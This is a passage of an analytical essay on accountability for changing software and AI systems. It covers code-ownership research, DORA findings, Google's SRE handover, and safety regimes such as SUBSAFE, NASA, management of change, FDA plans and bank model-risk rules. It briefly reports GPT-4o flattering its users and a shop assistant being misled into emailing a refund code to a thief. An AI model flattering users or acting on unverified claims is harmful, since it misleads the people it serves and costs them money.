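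Three years earlier, in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili had asked whether a company's organisation chart could predict which parts of Vista would fail. They studied 3,404 binaries (compiled program files) totalling more than 50 million lines of code, and calculated eight measures for each. These included the number of engineers who had edited the binary, the number of those who had since left, and how many parts of the organisation had made more than a tenth of the edits. Another measure was the seniority of the lowest-ranking manager whose staff had made at least three-quarters of the edits. The more senior this manager was, the less likely it seemed that anyone in particular was in charge of the binary.

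They used these measures to predict which binaries would be prone to failure in the six months after release, and compared those predictions with ones based on more familiar data.

| Basis of the prediction | Flagged binaries that were failure-prone | Failure-prone binaries that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of code changed | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
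| Dependencies on other code | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of code that tests had run | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organisational measures did best on both counts, but one of the eight was the number of edits, which also appears in the model based on code changes. The result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the organisation chart. It also comes from a single, very large product.

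Nagappan and colleagues also measured how much experience carried over between versions of Windows. An average of 31 engineers worked on each binary that Vista inherited from an earlier version, and only two of them had worked on the same binary for Windows Server 2003. A component can keep its name and its place on the organisation chart even when almost everyone who understands it has moved on.

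Physical distance seems to have mattered much less. *Does distributed development affect software quality?* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2009) compared Vista components built at one site with those built at several and found a negligible difference in failures.

### Weaker results elsewhere

Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka, in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, repeated the work on four Microsoft products and again found that ownership was related to quality. When their model flagged a source file as buggy, it was typically right about 74 per cent of the time, but it found only 38 per cent of the buggy files. DX's *Code ownership*, a newsletter summary of what appears to be the same study, reports that measures based on the organisation chart were only weakly related to bugs, which fits poorly with the Vista result.

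Open-source projects gave more mixed results. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) found that the link was strongest in Vista, weaker in the programming tool Eclipse and weakest in the Firefox browser. *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* (Foucault, Falleri and Blanc) later tested the link in seven Java projects. *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foucault, Teyton and colleagues, 2015) tested it across seven projects in six programming languages. For this study, the researchers checked the bug fixes by hand because automatic methods of identifying them made too many mistakes. *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (2024) reviews 79 studies and repeats the analysis on nine projects at one company, Brightsquid.

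The table gives the range of correlations with the number of bugs across the projects in each study. A correlation of 1 means two things rise together perfectly, −1 means one falls perfectly as the other rises, and 0 means no consistent relationship.

| Projects | Top contributor's share | Number of minor contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Seven Java projects | −0.52 to 0.60 | 0.27 to 0.77 |
| Seven projects in six languages | −0.62 to −0.02 | 0.56 to 0.80 |
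| Nine Brightsquid projects | −0.89 to −0.17 | −0.13 to 0.36 |

Strong ownership does not always go with fewer bugs, since not every figure in the middle column is clearly negative. The 0.60 comes from Equinox, a part of Eclipse, where packages with a dominant contributor had more bugs. That figure uses only the changes since the previous release. Over the project's whole history the same correlation was −0.49, and this change of sign makes the result a weak basis for reorganising a company.

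Brightsquid had the opposite pattern from Windows, with a strong link for the top share and almost none for minor contributors. Its projects had between two and nine developers each, which means few people can have made only a small share of the changes to a file.

### Size, headcount and difficult code

Larger components have more contributors and more bugs. When Foucault and colleagues controlled for size in the seven Java projects, the correlations between minor contributors and bugs fell to between 0.13 and 0.47, and four of the seven were no longer statistically significant.

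Counting minor contributors may also add nothing to counting all contributors. In their later seven-project study, Foucault and colleagues found that the two counts were almost interchangeable, with correlations of 0.90 or higher. In every project, the best predictor was size, the number of edits or the number of developers, and the top contributor's share added little in most of them. Unlike the engineers at Microsoft, between half and four-fifths of the people in these projects were minor contributors everywhere they worked.

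Difficulty is harder to allow for. A badly designed component has more bugs, and people from other teams come in to fix them, so its long list of contributors may be a result of the bugs rather than their cause. Comparing changes made before a release with failures after it helps a little, but a component that was difficult before release will usually be difficult afterwards too. Settling the question would require assigning owners to components at random, which none of these researchers did.

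Some evidence even points in the other direction. Rahman and Devanbu, whose work Foucault and colleagues summarise, looked at individual lines of code and found that code implicated in bugs was strongly associated with a single developer's work. One person working alone can know a piece of code thoroughly and still miss mistakes that a colleague would notice.

Studies of code review help reconcile these results. *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality* (Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) examined six releases of two large open-source systems, Qt and OpenStack. Between 13 and 58 per cent of apparently minor contributors were major ones once the researchers counted the changes they had reviewed. Components were more likely to have defects after release when a larger share of their contributors had done little writing or reviewing, even after allowing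 for size and the amount of change.

That result is the most useful one for AI systems. It suggests that the danger comes from people changing something they do not know well, and that they can get to know it by regularly reviewing changes. An accountable owner who reads every change to an assistant may therefore help a good deal, even without writing any of them. Merely being listed as the owner in a table probably has no such effect.

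### Approval boards and failure rates

Many large companies send software changes to a change advisory board, a committee from outside the development team that meets to approve or reject them. The research programme DORA, now part of Google, has surveyed software staff for more than a decade about how often their teams release changes, how long changes take to reach users, how many fail and how quickly the teams recover.

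*Accelerate* (2018), by DORA's founders Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reported that teams needing approval from an outside body released less often, took longer to deliver changes and recovered from failures more slowly. Their changes failed about as often as other teams' changes. Teams that relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process, performed better overall. DORA's 2019 report found that teams with outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, and again found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failures.

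DORA counts speed as part of performance, and a committee that meets once a week is bound to slow things down, so the figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against the boards than it looks. The failure rate is the fairer test, and there the boards showed no benefit. They may not work, or companies may impose them on their most fragile systems, which would have failed more often without them. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish these explanations.

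The finding fits the evidence on knowledge. A committee with forty changes on its agenda will understand few of them, while a colleague who works on the same code may understand every change they are sent to review. Amazon's disputed sign-off rule, if it existed, would have been somewhere between these two kinds of review, depending on whether the senior engineer knew the system.

DORA's surveys also support small, frequent releases. In 2019 the best teams released several times a day and reported that no more than 15 per cent of changes failed. The weakest released between once a month and once every six months, and reported that about half of theirs failed. DORA grouped the teams by these same measures, so the gap shows that speed and reliability tend to go together, but it does not show that releasing more often makes software reliable.

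### AI-assisted development

AI coding tools make this pattern harder to maintain. Google DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on a survey from June and July 2025. In that survey, 95 per cent of respondents relied on AI and more than 80 per cent believed it had made them more productive, but 30 per cent had little or no trust in the code it produced.

By 2025, teams that used more AI delivered more changes, but their releases were less stable. *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026), a report by the software vendor Encore, compares this with 2024, when DORA estimated that a 25 per cent rise in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5 per cent fall in throughput and a 7.2 per cent fall in stability. These percentages are estimates from a model of survey answers, so the fall in stability does not mean that 7.2 per cent more releases failed.

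DORA measures stability by the share of releases that fail or need unplanned repairs, so higher output alone does not explain the finding. Something about the changes or the checking had become worse. DORA suggested in 2024 that one reason may be that AI makes it easy to write large changes, which have tended to cause more trouble.

Google Cloud (2025) suggests that faster coding exposes weaknesses later in the process, in testing and the speed of feedback. Teams gained from AI when their systems were loosely connected, so that they could change one part without disturbing the rest, while teams with tightly connected systems and slow processes gained little or nothing. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA's work, told TechTarget he was not surprised that speed improved first, because there is always pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

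This is consistent with Romanchuk and Bondar's prediction that agents will produce changes faster than people can understand them, but it does not test that prediction, because the published findings do not include how long reviewers spent on each change. The survey is also well over a year old, and coding agents now do much more of the work.

### How Google hands over a running service

*Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by Google engineers, describes how developers at the company often hand the running of a service they built to a separate group of site reliability engineers. This is a rare example of a company letting one team refuse ownership of a growing system when another team offers it.

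The developers run a new service themselves at first. If they want the reliability engineers to take it over, those engineers carry out a production readiness review. They examine what the service depends on, how they would notice a failure, what they would do in an emergency, whether the service can handle more users and how the developers release changes. The reliability engineers accept the service and start answering its alarms only after the developers have fixed the most important problems and the engineers have learned how the service works.

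New products and major features also went through launch coordination, in which a small team took each one through a checklist built from earlier failures. According to the book, about five engineers handled more than 1,500 launches in three and a half years, or over 80 a year each. The checklist kept growing, since every mishap was a reason to add another question, and at one point adding one required a vice president's approval. Launches then happened in stages, starting with a few servers or a small percentage of users.

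After launch, an error budget limits how much the service may fail. A target of 99.9 per cent availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If a bad release takes the service down for 30 minutes, about 13 minutes remain. The developers can keep releasing while some budget is left. Once they have used it up, they stop releasing new features and work on reliability until the service is back within its target. Both sides agree on this rule in advance, so they don't have to argue about whether each release is worth the risk.

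Finally, if a service needs too much emergency work and its developers do not improve it, the reliability engineers can hand it back to the developers, who must then respond to its alarms again. This puts the engineers in a much stronger position than the bank employees who had to explain decisions they could not change.

This arrangement supplies the three things that a risk without an owner lacks. The review provides knowledge, the alarms create a duty, and the error budget and the right of return give the engineers authority. However, the evidence that it works is mostly Google's own account. Google's engineers did not compare similar services with and without the arrangement, and services that pass a demanding review would probably have been more reliable anyway.

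An availability target also does not measure whether an AI assistant behaves correctly. ChatGPT could have met a 99.9 per cent target while GPT-4o was flattering its users. Every server was working properly when the online shop's assistant emailed a refund code to a thief. A company could instead set a limit on wrong refunds, say one in 10,000, but it would need a way to find them without relying on customer complaints.

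### One responsible individual

Some companies use a simpler rule and make one named person responsible for each task or project. The journalist Adam Lashinsky reported in 2011 that each action item from a meeting at Apple had a "directly responsible individual", whose name appeared beside it. GitLab, a software company that publishes its staff handbook, uses the same title for the person who answers for a project's success or failure. That person consults others but does not need their agreement.

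Naming one responsible individual uses the Accountable column of a RACI matrix without the other three. It is quick to set up, everyone knows whom to ask, and that person can decide. It suits a task with an end, such as getting a feature ready by June. A deployed assistant has no end date, and the person responsible for it will sleep, go on holiday and change jobs. Google's reliability engineers take turns responding to alarms, so the duty stays with the team when people leave. But responsibility can also become diffuse within a team, so one person still needs to be on call at any given moment.

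As with the RACI matrix, the name has to go beside the whole assistant and not just beside each step.

None of the statistical studies described here compares projects that used a RACI matrix with similar projects that did not. They compare components by who changed or reviewed the code, and teams by how they approve releases. The matrix's central rule therefore rests on experience and indirect evidence, such as the success of a single safety lead in the sepsis experiment. A large company could test the matrix fairly cheaply by giving it to a random half of its teams and measuring how long each half takes to deal with faults that involve more than one team.

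### Why small steps are often safer

Google's engineers reported that about 70 per cent of their outages came from changes to a running system. The argument for making changes in small steps, rather than making fewer of them, is that the same amount of change does less damage when it is split up.

Suppose a team makes 50 changes, each with a 2 per cent chance of containing a fault. If the team releases them together, the chance of at least one fault is 64 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and any of the 50 changes could be the cause. Releasing them one at a time produces the same number of faults on average, but each fault appears just after a single change, so the team knows what to undo and can usually do so in minutes. If that change has reached only 1 per cent of users, the other 99 per cent never encounter the fault.

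Small changes are also easier to review. A reviewer can read 30 lines carefully but may only skim 3,000 before approving them. Teams that release every day get more practice at recovering from failures than teams that release twice a year.

I expect this argument to hold for almost all faults that appear quickly, do visible damage and go away when someone reverses the change.

### Where small steps stop helping

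Some harm takes longer to appear than any trial lasts. The false address in the shop's assistant had no effect for a month. By the time a slow fault is noticed, the team may have made dozens of further changes, and it again has a long list of possible causes to check.

A small trial can also miss rare harm. If a feature harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has less than a 10 per cent chance of producing even one case. The feature may then go to ten million people and harm about a thousand of them. A staged rollout protects users only from faults common enough to appear in the early stages, and only if someone is measuring the right thing. OpenAI was not measuring the right thing when it tested its flattering model.

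Reversing a change does not always reverse its effects. OpenAI could restore the old model in a day, but it could not undo the decisions people had made on the new model's advice. A change also becomes harder to undo as other changes come to rely on it. Trying to undo a change can also add to the harm, as when Knight Capital's attempt made its losses worse.

When a hazard comes from a combination of features, even a team that responds quickly can misdiagnose it. If the shop had noticed the theft, it would probably have blamed the newest feature, email, and switched it off. That would have stopped the thefts, but the assistant would still have treated strangers' claims about customers as true. The next feature to use its memory, perhaps one that changes delivery addresses, could have created the same vulnerability.

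The size of a step is therefore a poor guide to how much review it needs. Rewriting the assistant's greeting may change hundreds of lines and still be safe to release the same day. Letting it send money may take one line in a settings file, but someone who knows the whole assistant should review that line before release.

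## Safety regimes with long records

Software companies mostly decide for themselves which changes need a careful review. In some other industries, disasters led governments to set rules for this, and the oldest of these regimes has run for more than 60 years. These regimes offer some of the best evidence on whether an organisation can keep track of who is responsible for a system while the system, its staff and its budget all change. But the longest records come from submarines and chemical plants, which change slowly, and the regime designed for AI has hardly any record yet.

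### Submarines: one promise, three bodies

The US submarine Thresher sank on a deep test dive in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Sullivan (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003) told Congress that the exact cause is unknown, but the Navy believes a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. At its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. About 14 per cent were substandard. At that rate, the whole vessel would have had more than 400 substandard joints.

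The US Navy started its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, within two months of losing the USS Thresher in 1963. The programme is meant to ensure only that the hull keeps water out and that the submarine can recover if it floods. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Engineers draw a boundary around every part that matters to SUBSAFE's two aims, and the strict rules apply only inside it.

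Three independent parts of the Navy's ship-engineering command share the work:

- **The programme manager** runs the construction or overhaul, including its cost and schedule, and attests that the submarine is fit for sea.
- **The technical authority** sets the requirements. Named engineers hold written warrants for particular subjects, and they decide whether to allow an exception.
- **The safety and quality office** audits everyone's compliance.

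The programme manager presents the case for certification to a more senior official, with the other two bodies present. Any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves a problem. One person makes the final decision, as the RACI rule recommends, but the person with a deadline cannot relax the requirements.

The Navy will not certify a part without records made during the work, such as weld forms and pressure tests, each signed by the worker. Sullivan said this applies "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". Any later work inside the boundary, however small, requires a new record that the people who authorise, perform and certify the work must all sign. The Navy also inspects critical parts at fixed intervals, because metal can deteriorate even when nobody has changed anything.

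An online shop could draw a similar boundary around everything that affects where money goes. In the refund theft, the assistant gained a memory before it could issue refunds, so the memory would at first have been outside the boundary. Someone would have had to redraw the boundary to include the memory once the assistant could issue refunds. The Navy has redrawn its own boundary over the years, through a committee that includes both technical and programme managers.

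### The SUBSAFE record

Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, an average of one every three years. Since then it has lost one at sea, the Scorpion in 1968, which its safety programme, SUBSAFE, had not certified. According to NAVSEA, the command that runs the programme, the Navy has never lost a certified submarine.

The programme has decayed at least once. In the mid-1980s, audits and a run of faulty components led the Navy to commission a review by senior engineers. They found complacency "fostered by past success" and staff who had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. This is the drift Vaughan described at NASA, but here the Navy's own auditors noticed it before a submarine was lost.

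A safety regime with a long record can still miss fraud. Between 1985 and 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness results for more than 240 batches of steel made for Navy submarines. The paperwork looked complete, and it was a colleague at the foundry who uncovered the fraud. Signed test results are reliable only if the people who sign them are honest, so an auditor sometimes has to repeat the test as well as read the form.

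Sullivan described SUBSAFE's dependence on experienced engineers but did not say what it cost. From 1998 his command hired more than 1,000 engineers to replace an ageing workforce, but ended up with only 300 more than before. He told Congress he was still worried about having enough people to oversee submarine work properly.

### NASA's attempts to copy it

NASA was already studying SUBSAFE when it lost the space shuttle Columbia. A joint NASA and U.S. Navy team began work in August 2002, and its *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) appeared that December, six weeks before the accident. NASA had not yet made its own safety staff independent, although it knew how the Navy had done so.

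The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA's safety offices had lacked independence for decades. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress made NASA set up separate safety offices, but the programmes they oversaw also funded them. After the Challenger disaster, NASA created a headquarters safety office but did not give it the direct authority that investigators had recommended. Government auditors found in 1990 that safety offices at the field centres still got most of their funds from the activities they were judging. Reviews in 1999 and 2002 reached similar conclusions. NASA told the board that any employee could halt an operation at the first sign of trouble, but the board found that this was not true in practice.

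The board compared NASA unfavourably with the Navy. SUBSAFE seldom granted exceptions, but NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 shuttle items whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. The shuttle's programme manager also had to trade safety against cost and schedule, which the Navy's structure does not let its programme managers do.

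The board called for an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements and "all waivers to them" (quoted in Spaceflight Now). Board member Stephen Turcotte explained, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins" (quoted by the aviation reporter Warwick). The board's chairman, Harold Gehman, expected cost and schedule pressure to return within 12 to 18 months and did not want safety to depend on managers stepping in at the last moment, SpaceNews reported.

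NASA first imitated the Navy's warrants. By 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, it had replaced them with a system that ran largely through the directors of its field centres. That summer, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both recorded "no go" for a shuttle launch, because foam might break off the fuel tank as it had on Columbia's last flight. Griffin decided to launch. Neither official pressed the objection, because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if foam had damaged the shuttle. The flight landed safely.

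This was an improvement on the Challenger decision, because the objections reached the top of the agency in writing and the person who overruled them was identifiable. It does not show whether the two officials could have stopped the launch by insisting. In 2002 a task force had proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" to every launch, so that no launch could go ahead without its consent. Under that rule, the two recorded objections would probably have been enough to stop the launch.

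The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence that the new authority made it safer. Two of the first 113 flights had ended in disaster, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row is about two in three (0.982 to the 22nd power is roughly 0.67). NASA had also redesigned the tank and begun inspecting the shuttle in orbit, which could also have made flights safer. These technical repairs were incomplete at first. An independent group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next launch, according to BTW Media, and the next flight shed another large piece of foam.

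### Chemical plants: reviewing the temporary pipe

In March 1974, staff at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, found a crack in one of six linked reactors. To keep the plant running, they removed the reactor and joined its neighbours with a temporary pipe, which they sketched in chalk on the workshop floor. The post of works engineer was vacant, and nobody left on site had the training to calculate the forces on a bent pipe between two flexible joints. The pipe gave way on 1 June, and the explosion killed 28 people. The official inquiry found that those involved had seen the job as routine plumbing.

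Because of Flixborough, the industry adopted management of change, a formal procedure for reviewing alterations to a hazardous plant before anyone makes them. US law has required it since 1992 (29 CFR 1910.119(l)). Before a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. Workers whose jobs the change affects must receive training before the plant restarts.

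The review requirement covers changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and exempts only a "replacement in kind", which meets the same design specification as the old part. An identical valve needs no review, while a valve made of a different alloy may. Nobody has a specification of an AI model's behaviour complete enough to show that a supplier's new version is a replacement in kind, though the new version can look like one because it has the same name and accepts the same requests.

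The rule lets each company decide who signs. Under the rule, companies review changes one at a time, but another part of the same regulation makes up for this by requiring the plant to update its hazard analysis at least every five years. The two reviews can catch different things, and the scheduled one takes place even if nobody recognised a change when it happened.

### When the form comes after the change

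The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot impose fines, has found several cases in which a company had a review procedure but did not follow it. BP's refinery in Texas City required a review before anyone put an office trailer near a processing unit. Staff began a review for a contractors' trailer, but people moved in before the company had completed the actions the review required. In March 2005, a nearby unit overflowed during a restart, and the vapour exploded. All 15 people who died were in or near trailers.

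The other case developed over 12 years. In 2001 the Williams chemical plant in Geismar, Louisiana, added valves to a pair of heat exchangers so that staff could clean one while the other kept running. The company reviewed the change only after it was already using the valves, and the reviewers missed that closing them would cut off an exchanger from its pressure-relief valve. Hazard analysts later spotted the danger and recommended keeping a valve open, but staff protected only the exchanger in use. In June 2013 someone let hot water into the idle one. The water heated liquid propane trapped inside, which expanded and burst the exchanger, killing two workers.

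The Geismar plant ran safely with the new valves for over a decade, far longer than any practical trial would last. The calendar-based review worked, but the company lost the benefit by carrying out only half of its advice. Someone needed to check the finished repair against the recommendation, as SUBSAFE's auditors check the installed part against its record.

Like other accident investigations, these cases cannot show how often the rule works, since a large refinery may review hundreds of changes a year without an explosion. The main drawback of so many reviews is that each one takes an engineer's time, which gives busy staff a reason to call a change a replacement in kind or to fill in the form later. A company could measure how often forms are late by comparing the dates on its review forms with the dates on its work orders.

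### Medical devices: approving updates in advance

A US manufacturer that significantly alters an approved medical device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. Reapplying is slow for software that improves as it learns from more patients. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets the manufacturer make the changes in the plan without a new marketing application. FDA (2024) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, assess their impact, and set out the methods for developing, testing and releasing them. The agency reissued its advice in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025).

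A hypothetical product reads brain scans of adults and moves those with suspected bleeds to the top of a radiologist's queue. Its plan allows yearly retraining and use with two more scanner models. Each new version must find at least 95 per cent of the bleeds in a test set and raise false alarms on no more than 10 per cent of healthy scans.

| Proposed update | New FDA application? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
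| Retrain on more adult scans; finds 96% of bleeds with 8% false alarms | No | The plan covers it and it passes |
| The same retraining, but finds 93% | Not releasable under the plan | It fails the agreed test |
| Add one of the two listed scanners, with passing results | No | The plan covers it |
| Read children's scans | Yes | The plan covers adults only |
| Tell radiologists which scans they need not read | Yes | The product would have a new purpose |
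| Lower the pass mark to 92% | Yes | This changes the plan itself |

The FDA approves the plan once, and the manufacturer then signs off each update under its own quality system. The manufacturer cannot loosen the standard without going back to the regulator, and this restriction matters most for limiting organisational drift. At NASA, by contrast, the people who judged each flight's damage also set the standard for the next flight.

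Under the advice, manufacturers should also describe how their planned modifications would affect one another and what their combined effect would be. That would not cover growth the manufacturer did not plan. For example, if radiologists came to trust the queue so much that they left the cases at the bottom until morning, a missed bleed would become more dangerous even though nobody had updated the software.

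A fixed test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If each bad version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, a company that tries 20 of them has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰). A good plan would need fresh test data or a limit on attempts.

Much of the work comes early, because the manufacturer has to predict its updates and the FDA has to judge a test before seeing the versions it will be used on. It is too soon to know whether devices with plans cause less harm than devices without them. For a company with an AI assistant, the idea is still a useful refinement of sorting changes into tiers, because someone has to write down the limits before a popular feature makes them inconvenient.

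### Banks: the model owner and the model inventory

Banks use mathematical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much money the bank might lose. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. It sets out how banks should control these models.

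The guidance gave every model an owner, normally in the business unit that used it, with "ultimate accountability for model use and performance". Independent validators tested the model, and risk-control staff could restrict its use. Internal auditors checked that both groups did their jobs. Someone also had to keep a firm-wide inventory listing each model's purpose, any limits on its use and the people responsible for it. Surveys of AI users have not collected that last piece of information. Material changes needed new validation, and banks were to review every model at least once a year.

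The guidance called for validators to provide "effective challenge", which depends on incentives, competence and influence. These correspond closely to duty, knowledge and authority, and no one owns a risk when those are missing. The guidance also warned that a model's users are less likely to question it when its errors benefit them.

A failure at JPMorgan Chase nine months later showed that a bank can have these roles and still go wrong if its reviewers lack the time and influence to act independently. In January 2012 the bank's investment office adopted a new model of how much it could lose on a bad day, which cut the estimate by about half. The bank's own investigation found that a group independent of the traders had approved the model in a hurry, under pressure from the office that wanted it. The model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting, and an error in them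 made the risk look smaller. The office lost more than $6 billion that year.

### What replaced SR 11-7

The regulators withdrew the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026 and issued a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2.

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A model owner with ultimate accountability | Clear roles, with individuals responsible for key activities |
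| Inventory | A specific party should keep one for the whole firm | Described as common industry practice |
| Using a model for something new | A reason for particular concern | Sound practice includes considering more analysis and reviewing controls |
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Generative AI and AI agents | Not mentioned | Excluded as "novel and rapidly evolving" |
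| Ignoring the guidance | Falls short of "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

Regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law, but they can no longer object merely because a bank has no owner for a model. A proportionate approach has some merit, since a small bank with three simple models does not need a validation department. But because of the exclusion, the only guidance that dealt with models in detail did not cover the systems most likely to gain tools and permissions. In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators promised to ask for information on banks' use of AI.

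On 4 November the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the current US administration's name for AI. The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure rather than to technical sophistication. For example, a simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026).

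Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the suggested roles. A bank may identify an accountable executive and an owner for each use, keep a complete inventory, and require approval at important stages. It may reassess a system after a material change, looking at its permissions, its links to other systems and whether its actions can be reversed. These measures would suit a growing AI agent better than SR 11-7 did, but the law firm points out that none of them is enforceable.

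Tolomia (2026) reports in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that examiners now raise AI governance, suppliers and kill switches in routine examinations. The consequences for a bank that answers poorly are in dispute. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's leading Democrat has urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks.

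### The UK's named managers

Britain attached responsibility to people instead of models. A parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided blame for the financial crisis and other scandals by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime began for banks in March 2016 and covered most other financial firms by the end of 2019.

A regulator must approve each senior manager, who has a written statement of responsibilities. The firm also keeps a map of how these responsibilities fit together, so that any gap should be visible. When a manager leaves, the firm must take reasonable steps to give the successor the information the job requires. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A harsher version would have made managers prove that they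 had taken such steps, but Parliament dropped it before it took effect.

The bank TSB's move to a new computer platform is a close parallel to a growing software system. When TSB moved its customers in April 2018, up to 1.9 million people lost access to online banking. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, also fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620. He was responsible for the supplier running the platform, and the regulator found that he had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier and its subcontractors were ready.

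He was senior enough to demand better evidence, so he was not obviously in a moral crumple zone. His case gives other managers a reason to demand it too. But as at Boeing and Knight Capital, naming a responsible person did not prevent the failure.

A new statement of responsibilities is due when a manager's duties change significantly, but a system may change without altering anyone's duties. The online shop's assistant could have gained memory, refunds and email while every manager's statement stayed accurate, so the regime would need to be combined with something like management of change.

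When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed said the regime was improving individual behaviour. Firms have a reason to tell their regulator this, and the survey had no comparison group. A better test could have compared banks with the firms that joined the regime three years later. Regulators have punished few senior managers under the regime, which could mean that managers became more careful or that it is difficult to prove what one person should have done.

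The burdens are easier to see. Firms wait for regulators to approve appointments, and they spend money on records that would protect their managers in an investigation. In July 2025 the government proposed reforms intended to halve the burden. A record written mainly to defend a manager may understate a known weakness, making it harder for the next manager to learn about it.

### How to tell whether a regime held up

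In SUBSAFE's first 40 years, the Navy lost one submarine, the uncertified Scorpion. At the old rate of one loss every three years, it would have lost about 13. But this comparison overstates the programme's effect, because many of the earlier losses involved primitive boats from before the Second World War. Nuclear submarines alone don't provide a reliable earlier rate, because they had been at sea for less than nine years when Thresher sank, and a single loss is too little to establish one.

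The Soviet and Russian fleets, which offer a rough comparison, lost the submarines K-8, K-219, Komsomolets and Kursk between 1970 and 2000. All four disasters began with fires or explosions, which SUBSAFE does not cover. The US Navy's better record must therefore be partly due to its other safety programmes, its money or its training. SUBSAFE's narrow scope also means that some losses do not count as failures of the programme, such as that of the submarine Miami, which the US Navy scrapped after a shipyard worker set fire to it in 2012.

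The Navy also has advantages that an AI company lacks. It operates a few dozen submarines, pays for the whole programme, and can keep a vessel in port. It changed SUBSAFE's basic criterion 37 times in the first 11 years, about once every three or four months, while some AI products change every day. Requiring the full set of signatures for every update would either stop development or produce the hurried approvals that Romanchuk and Bondar describe. Copying the boundary is more practical, because most updates would fall outside it.

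Researchers also choose which regimes to study. They study SUBSAFE because it seems to work, and NASA's safety offices because NASA lost two shuttles. A regime that a company quietly abandoned without an accident may leave no public record. When US regulators replaced SR 11-7, they cited supervisory experience and industry feedback, which are hard for outsiders to check. They gave no figures on whether banks that followed the guidance had fewer model failures.

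A safety regime is better judged by whether it detects and corrects its own decay than by how many disasters it has had. SUBSAFE's auditors found complacency in the 1980s, and the Navy tightened the programme. NASA's reviewers found in 1990, 1999 and 2002 that its safety offices were weak and lacked independence, but NASA left the main weakness in place. The Navy's safety office could block a submarine's certification by withholding its agreement, whereas NASA's reviewers could only make recommendations. That difference may explain the two responses, but two organisations are a small sample, and the Navy may have had better leaders at the time.

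An AI company can run this test before a disaster happens. Each year it could send its sign-off reviewers a few deliberately flawed changes, such as a harmless-looking setting that would give an assistant access to payments, and stop any they approved from being released. The share that reviewers caught would measure their knowledge. The company could then test their authority by checking whether a reviewer could delay a real launch that the sales director wanted.

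## What current AI rules and company policies assign, and to whom

A company can test whether its reviewers have real authority, but outsiders have to start with the documents that are supposed to grant that authority. For each document, it helps to ask who the accountable owner is, who can stop a release, whether expanding the system's scope triggers a new review, and whether the rules cover the developer's own use of its models.

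Seven documents matter most for the largest AI developers:

- The EU's AI Act is binding law. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.
- The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter concerns systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models.
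- California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Most of its duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations.
- The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a two-page voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026.
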